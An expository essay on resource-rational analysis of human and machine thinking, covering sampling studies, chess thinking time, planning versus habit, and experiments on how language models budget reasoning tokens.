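Experiments can only help if some result would count against the theory. Lieder and Griffiths describe resource-rational analysis as a cycle:

1. Define the problem that the mind has to solve.
2. Assume a set of mental operations and a cost for each.
3. Find the algorithm that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
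5. If they differ, revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

When a prediction fails, researchers therefore return to the first two steps and never question the idea that people make good use of their resources. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they call their approach a "methodological device". Yet in the same article they write that bounded optimality offers a "realistic normative standard" for how people think. In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality* (2020), the philosopher Matteo Colombo finds the approach convincing as a method but not as a standard for judging whether people are rational.

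Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014), in *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, write that the optimality assumption in work of this kind is "maintained (but not tested)". The researcher instead tests a theory of the limits. They cite a study by Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen in which people made a long series of quick choices between two options and took longer over each choice than the best strategy would. Holmes and Cohen then added two limits to their model: people judge time imprecisely, and fine adjustments to a strategy take effort.

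The new limit could be a real discovery or a convenient excuse, and evidence from other tests can help show which. If an imprecise sense of time explains the delay, people who are better at judging intervals should come closer to the best strategy. If each experiment needs a new limit that no other experiment confirms, the limits don't explain anything.

Lewis and colleagues show that the method can at least test theories about the machine. In one task, people heard a tone and saw a pattern. They had to name the pitch aloud and then press a button for the pattern, earning more for speed and losing points for responding in the wrong order. Many psychologists took the pattern of delays in such tasks as evidence of a bottleneck, meaning that the mind can select only one response at a time. Lewis and colleagues derived the best program for a machine with the bottleneck and for one without it.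 Both programs produced the general pattern of delays, since leaving a gap between responses helps keep them in order, so that pattern alone was poor evidence for a bottleneck.

In a reading task, Lewis and colleagues compared machines with and without the delays that occur in real eye movements. The machine with all the delays matched people's fixation times best and the one with none did worst, even though each machine had the noise level that suited it best. This kind of result can refute a claim about the machine. They say the framework itself "cannot be falsified", only found more or less useful. That is reasonable for a method, but it means that a successful model is not by itself evidence that people are rational.

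### Separating limits from goals

Even a well-designed test can fail to distinguish between two explanations. Suppose a customer stays with a phone company without comparing prices, although there is a 50% chance that a competitor is $20 cheaper. Perhaps comparing would take an hour that the customer values at $12, which is more than the expected saving of $10. Or perhaps comparing would take only $1 worth of effort, but the customer likes the company enough to pay $25 extra to stay, so no result could change the decision.

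Telling customers that the competitor is $20 cheaper would separate these explanations. The first kind of customer would switch and the second would stay, and their choices would show what they want because they would no longer have to work out the saving themselves. Raising the possible saving to $60 wouldn't separate the explanations, because both kinds of customer would then compare prices.

The same ambiguity arises in the Wason selection task, a famous reasoning test. Four cards show A, K, 7 and 2, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The right answer is A and 2, because only an A paired with a number other than 7 would break the rule. In the data that Lewis and colleagues discuss, 4% of people gave this answer, 46% chose A and 7, and 33%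 chose only A.

Following an earlier analysis by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, Lewis and colleagues calculated the best answer for each combination of two goals and two environments. The goal was either to check the rule on these four cards or to learn as much as possible about whether such rules hold in general, and the features in the rule were either common or rare. Choosing A and 7, the most common mistake, was best only when the goal was to learn in general and the features were rare, so Lewis and colleagues explain it by a different goal. They suggest that people who made the next most common mistake, choosing only A, are more sensitive to the time that thinking takes. Both explanations are possible, but the card choices don't separately measure anyone's goals or sensitivity to time.

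Software that assists people needs to distinguish a user who has made a mistake and needs help from a user who has unusual aims and needs to be left alone. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) built a model that estimates a person's goals together with a limit on how much inference the person does. This is possible with enough observations, because limited inference and unusual goals lead to different patterns of behavior. Someone who plans only a few steps ahead will make mistakes mainly when the consequences are distant, while someone with a different goal will depart from the expected choice even when the problem is easy.

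Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) concentrate on memory in *More Than Irrational*. Their simulated user sees an object in one room of a T-shaped maze and has to walk to the matching end of the corridor. The user's memory of the object can fade or change along the way. The user acts sensibly on what it remembers, so a wrong turn comes from a false belief. An assistant watches the moves and keeps guesses about both how quickly the user forgets and what the user remembers now. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that made the move likely. The assistant could identify the memory limit from fewer than 100 steps and use this estimate to decide whether to offer a small reminder or tell the user where to go.

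But the assistant already knows the maze's layout, how memory generally fades, and what the user is trying to do. Zhu and colleagues avoid the hardest part of the problem by fixing the goal in advance, and they tested the method only on simulated users. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, offer a more general mathematical language, in which an agent's memory can itself result from choices that use resources. They leave fitting such models to real behavior for later work.

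## Whether people, animals and AI systems ration their thinking

To find out whether someone rations their thinking, a researcher has to change what that person gains or loses by thinking longer. Showing that harder problems take longer isn't enough, because that is also true of someone who works on each problem until it is finished. The clearest test changes what the person loses by thinking longer and keeps the problem the same.

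### Deciding on very few samples

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated how much thinking would be best for someone who decides by sampling. In their simplest case, a person chooses between two options, such as a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. The person imagines a few ways the traffic might turn out and takes the route that is better in most of them. Each imagined case is one sample, and it takes time they could have used for other decisions.

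Suppose a right choice earns a point, a wrong choice loses one, and each sample takes a second. If the probability that the bridge is better is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the model gives these results:

| Samples per decision | Right choices | Points per hour if acting takes 5 seconds | Points per hour if acting takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 200 | 57 |
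| 3 | 70% | 180 | 63 |
| 5 | 71% | 154 | 62 |

Someone who knew the exact probabilities would be right 75% of the time, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling, because further samples take too much time away from later decisions. If mistakes carry no penalty and a sample takes as long as an action, it is best to guess without sampling. At a dollar per right answer and a second per action, 100 random guesses earn $50 on average. A person who drew one sample each time could make only 50 decisions in those 100 seconds, and would have to get every one right to earn as much.

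The calculation holds only if the saved time is useful for further decisions, which may not be true for someone who faces a single important choice. The person also has to be able to draw samples with the right probabilities, which may itself take a lot of computing.

Two experiments fit the idea that each person decides by drawing only a few samples, but they don't show that people do this because more samples would take too long. Vul and colleagues point to one on learning categories, in which the average answers of more than 100 people were close to ideal, but each person seemed to apply only one or a few of the possible rules. In the other, people estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median estimate was about right, but individual answers were spread out much like the possible baking times.

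Vul and colleagues used 25 published studies of probability matching, a common habit in guessing games, to examine whether people sample more when more is at stake. If a light comes on at the left 70% of the time and at the right otherwise, the best policy is always to guess left. Many people guess left only about 70% of the time, so they are right 58% of the time instead of 70%. Someone who imagined one outcome before each guess and then bet on it would also guess left about 70% of the time.

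People came closer to the best policy in studies where following it would earn them more money. The correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This is some evidence of rationing, but the studies differed in many other ways. Vul and colleagues also had to infer the number of samples from people's choices, and higher stakes might just have made people pay more attention.

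### Which fallacies this can explain

Probability matching can be a good policy for someone with many small decisions to make, even though it looks irrational when each guess is considered alone. Gershman and colleagues explain some other biases the same way.

The argument explains some errors better than others. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people judged a woman they had read about more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A person who estimated the two probabilities from separate small samples would sometimes make this mistake. Suppose the true probabilities are 10% and 20%, and the person draws one sample for each. The narrower description then gets the higher estimate 8% of the time, and the broader one 18% of the time. Fair sampling can therefore explain occasional mistakes, but explaining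 why most people made the same one requires a further assumption, such as that the description of the woman makes some possibilities come to mind too easily.

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence that people use few samples. They made 121 board games, mostly unfamiliar variations on tic-tac-toe, and asked 238 people to judge from the rules alone how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was. They compared the answers with those of a model that simulates a few complete games and looks only one move ahead at each turn. This model explained 81% of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained 65%, and one that played at random explained 47%.

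People's judgements varied about as much as they would if each person had imagined between five and seven games. The simple model was about 700 times faster than the deeper one, and its judgements matched optimal play far better than random play did. So people seem to use a method that takes little computation and works fairly well. But Collins and colleagues didn't vary how much effort thinking took in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would imagine more games if they had more to gain.

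### Thinking time in chess

Chess is a better test because players have limited time and lose if their clock runs out. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed 519 million moves from 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. They left out the first moves of each game, which players often prepare in advance.

For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking could help. They compared the move it chose after looking one move ahead with the move it chose after looking about 15 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. The benefit of thinking was the difference in the probability of winning. For example, if the first move gives a 50% chance of winning and the second gives 90%, the benefit is 0.4.

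Players thought longer when the benefit was larger. In games with 60 seconds per player, they spent about 0.67 seconds more on positions with a benefit of 0.4 than on positions with no benefit. In games with 600 seconds per player, the difference was about 6.7 seconds. Stronger players responded more to the benefit, although Russek and colleagues call this effect modest.

A player can't know the exact benefit of thinking beforehand, so the researchers also estimated the expected benefit, given how uncertain the value of each move was. This estimate predicted thinking time better. Players slowed down when there was good reason to doubt the quick move, even if it turned out to be the best one.

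The researchers used the games to calculate how much a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down. Losing a few seconds matters much more to a player who has almost run out of time than to one with plenty left. They then used this to work out the longest thinking time that each benefit justified. The result matched two patterns in the data: players thought longer in slower games, and their thinking time rose less steeply as the benefit grew.

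Players only partly matched the calculation. It implies that they should move faster and faster as their time runs out, but they moved slowest in the middle of their allotted time, and the amount of time left affected them less than it should have. They also played more slowly in slower games, even with the same time left and the same benefit from thinking. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a usual thinking time for each kind of game, which would be a rough substitute for working out at every move how much the lost time would hurt them.

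This is stronger evidence than the sampling studies because it measures what players lose by thinking longer as well as what they gain. But players were not randomly assigned to fast or slow games, and positions where thinking helps more may also be harder or have more plausible moves. People take longer over harder choices even if they never consider whether the extra time is worthwhile.

### Planning and habit

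Researchers who study animals have concentrated on a different choice, whether to plan ahead or act from habit using stored values. They can tell the two apart by making the food at the end of one path in a maze unpleasant. A rat that plans avoids that path at once, while a rat acting from habit keeps taking it until new experience lowers the path's stored value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rat new to a maze gets 0.5 units of food per trip by acting on its stored values and would get 0.8 by planning, and that the time needed to plan is worth 0.1 units. Planning is worthwhile because it gains 0.3 units. After hundreds of trips, the stored values have improved and the rat gets 0.78 units from them, so planning would gain only 0.02, which is less than the time is worth. An animal that weighs the gain from planning against the time it takes should therefore plan at first and act from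 habit after long practice.

Gershman and colleagues suggest that the brain learns a stored value for using its planning system, which would produce this pattern. A brain that relied on whichever system was currently more accurate, regardless of the time and effort planning takes, would produce it too. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the time and effort planning takes, or the reward for a good choice, without changing either system's accuracy.

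Some later work on people comes close to this. Russek and colleagues cite many studies in which people put more mental effort into a task when the rewards were higher. But researchers have mostly used simple laboratory tasks to test models of when to plan, and in most of these experiments they assumed a cost of thinking without measuring it. Researchers also disagree about whether the tasks measure planning at all. Someone who repeats a short task many times can learn a rule such as "after a win on this side, make the same first choice again", and by following it can make the same choices as a planner without looking ahead.

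The evidence from animals is thinner. Some studies suggest that animals, like people, balance accuracy against time when they decide how long to weigh up evidence, though other work challenges this. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that the effort of planning controls the switch to habit, as the 2015 proposal requires.

### Training a language model to save tokens

AI researchers can set the cost of thinking directly. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it uses more of them if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with a reward that charges for each token of reasoning:

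reward = log(probability of the right answer with the reasoning) − log(probability of the right answer without it) − price × number of tokens

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% without any reasoning, 80% after a 40-token explanation and 90% after a 60-token one. Each explanation's score is the natural log of the factor by which it raises this probability, minus a penalty for each token. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the shorter explanation scores 1.39 − 0.40 = 0.99 and the longer one 1.50 − 0.60 = 0.90. With a penalty of 0.001, the longer one scores higher. The researchers set the penalty at 0.1, so ten extra tokens are worthwhile only if they multiply the probability of the right answer by about 2.7.

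The formula is closely related to the expected value of computation, but it measures the gain afterwards, using the known right answer. The model doesn't have that answer for a new question, so it has to learn to predict when reasoning will help. In each round of training, the model generated four pieces of reasoning for every question. The researchers kept those that scored above the average for that question and trained the model to produce more like them.

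They tested this on two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, using questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic. For comparison, they trained the same models with STaR, an older method that keeps any reasoning that leads to the right answer, whatever its length. With the penalty on tokens, the smaller model used 171 tokens per question instead of 223, and the larger one used 146 instead of 215. Accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

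A model could also save tokens by writing less on every question, so De Sabbata and colleagues compared hard questions with easy ones, which the model could already answer without reasoning. After training with the token penalty, the smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer after training with STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% with either method. So the penalty made the smaller model more selective, while the larger one mostly wrote less overall. The experiment used only one penalty size, so it doesn't show whether either model would adjust to a different one.

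### Adapting without a price

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue that models can learn to use computation efficiently even without a penalty for using more. They gave models a table of trials in which several variables were on or off, and a rule linking two of the variables to an outcome. The models had to identify the two variables. They could test one pair after another against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each one ruled out.

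With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. If the outcome occurs only when both variables in the correct pair are on, a trial in which eight variables are on and the outcome occurs leaves 28 possible pairs. If exactly one of the two must be on, the same trial leaves 64, so elimination is less useful.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek-R1 and one of the Qwen versions are reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were more. They shifted less when the rule made elimination less useful, and the Qwen models then almost always tested pairs.

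This shows that the models adapt their methods to the problem, but Hu and colleagues go further and call it evidence that resource rationality emerges by itself. Their experiment varied the difficulty of the problems but not the penalty for using more computation. A model that had learned in training which method usually works for which problem would behave the same way. Hu and colleagues themselves suggest that longer reasoning might reflect the models' limited ability to keep track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate allocation of effort.

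### One budget for a whole exam

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a single token budget for a whole mathematics exam, so tokens used on one question were no longer available for the others. Each model took exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. It saw all the questions and their point values at the start, and could answer them in any order or skip some.

The researchers tested seven reasoning models: two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of Qwen3, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They measured how closely the number of tokens a model used on a question correlated with the question's position in the exam, difficulty and point value. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

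| Correlation of tokens used with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models tended to put less effort into later questions, with an average correlation of −0.34 between effort and position. The points a question was worth made almost no difference. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, and in the longest exams the five smaller models made a serious attempt at only 40% of the questions. On one set of ten-question exams, the seven models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve even with a much larger budget.

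When the easiest questions were worth the most points, a model could do well by starting with them. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro did so when the easy questions came first. When the hard questions came first, both models still tended to start at the top, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. Telling models to plan their budget led most of them to attempt more questions in the longest exams, but it didn't make them favor the ones worth more points.

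The models may have run out of tokens partly because they had no running count of how many they had used, but that would not explain why they ignored the points printed beside each question. The results are compatible with what Hu and colleagues found, because a model can choose a suitable method for a problem and still fail to account for what else it could do with the same tokens.

Tests on a wider range of models found similar weaknesses. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested 20 models, including some from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families. Each model got a set of about 30 problems and half the tokens it had previously used to attempt them all. Before starting, it had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each one. The researchers used the earlier attempts to score the plans, with 0 for attempting problems in random order and 1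 for the best possible plan.

The average score was 0.10 if the model could use more or fewer tokens on a problem than it had planned. It fell to −0.60 if the model had to keep to its plan and got no credit for a problem to which it had given too few tokens. The second score is somewhat harsh, because the random plans didn't have to meet this condition and a model that knew its limit might have found a shorter solution. Still, the models clearly misjudged how many tokens they needed. Dividing the budget equally among the problems they had chosen would have closed 57% of the gap between the two scores.

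Models that reason at greater length weren't consistently better at planning, but they were better at skipping questions that had no answer. Both studies used models older than the strongest available at the end of 2026, so newer models may do better.

Users of some commercial models do part of the rationing by choosing the model's effort setting. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) found that raising GPT-5.5 from "high" to "xhigh" improved its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions by only 0.3 percentage points but used about 70% more tokens. Researchers have also begun to train models to ration their own thinking. Fan and colleagues describe a 2026 method called ROI-Reasoning that trains a model to solve or skip each question under a shared budget, though the model must take the questions in a fixed order.
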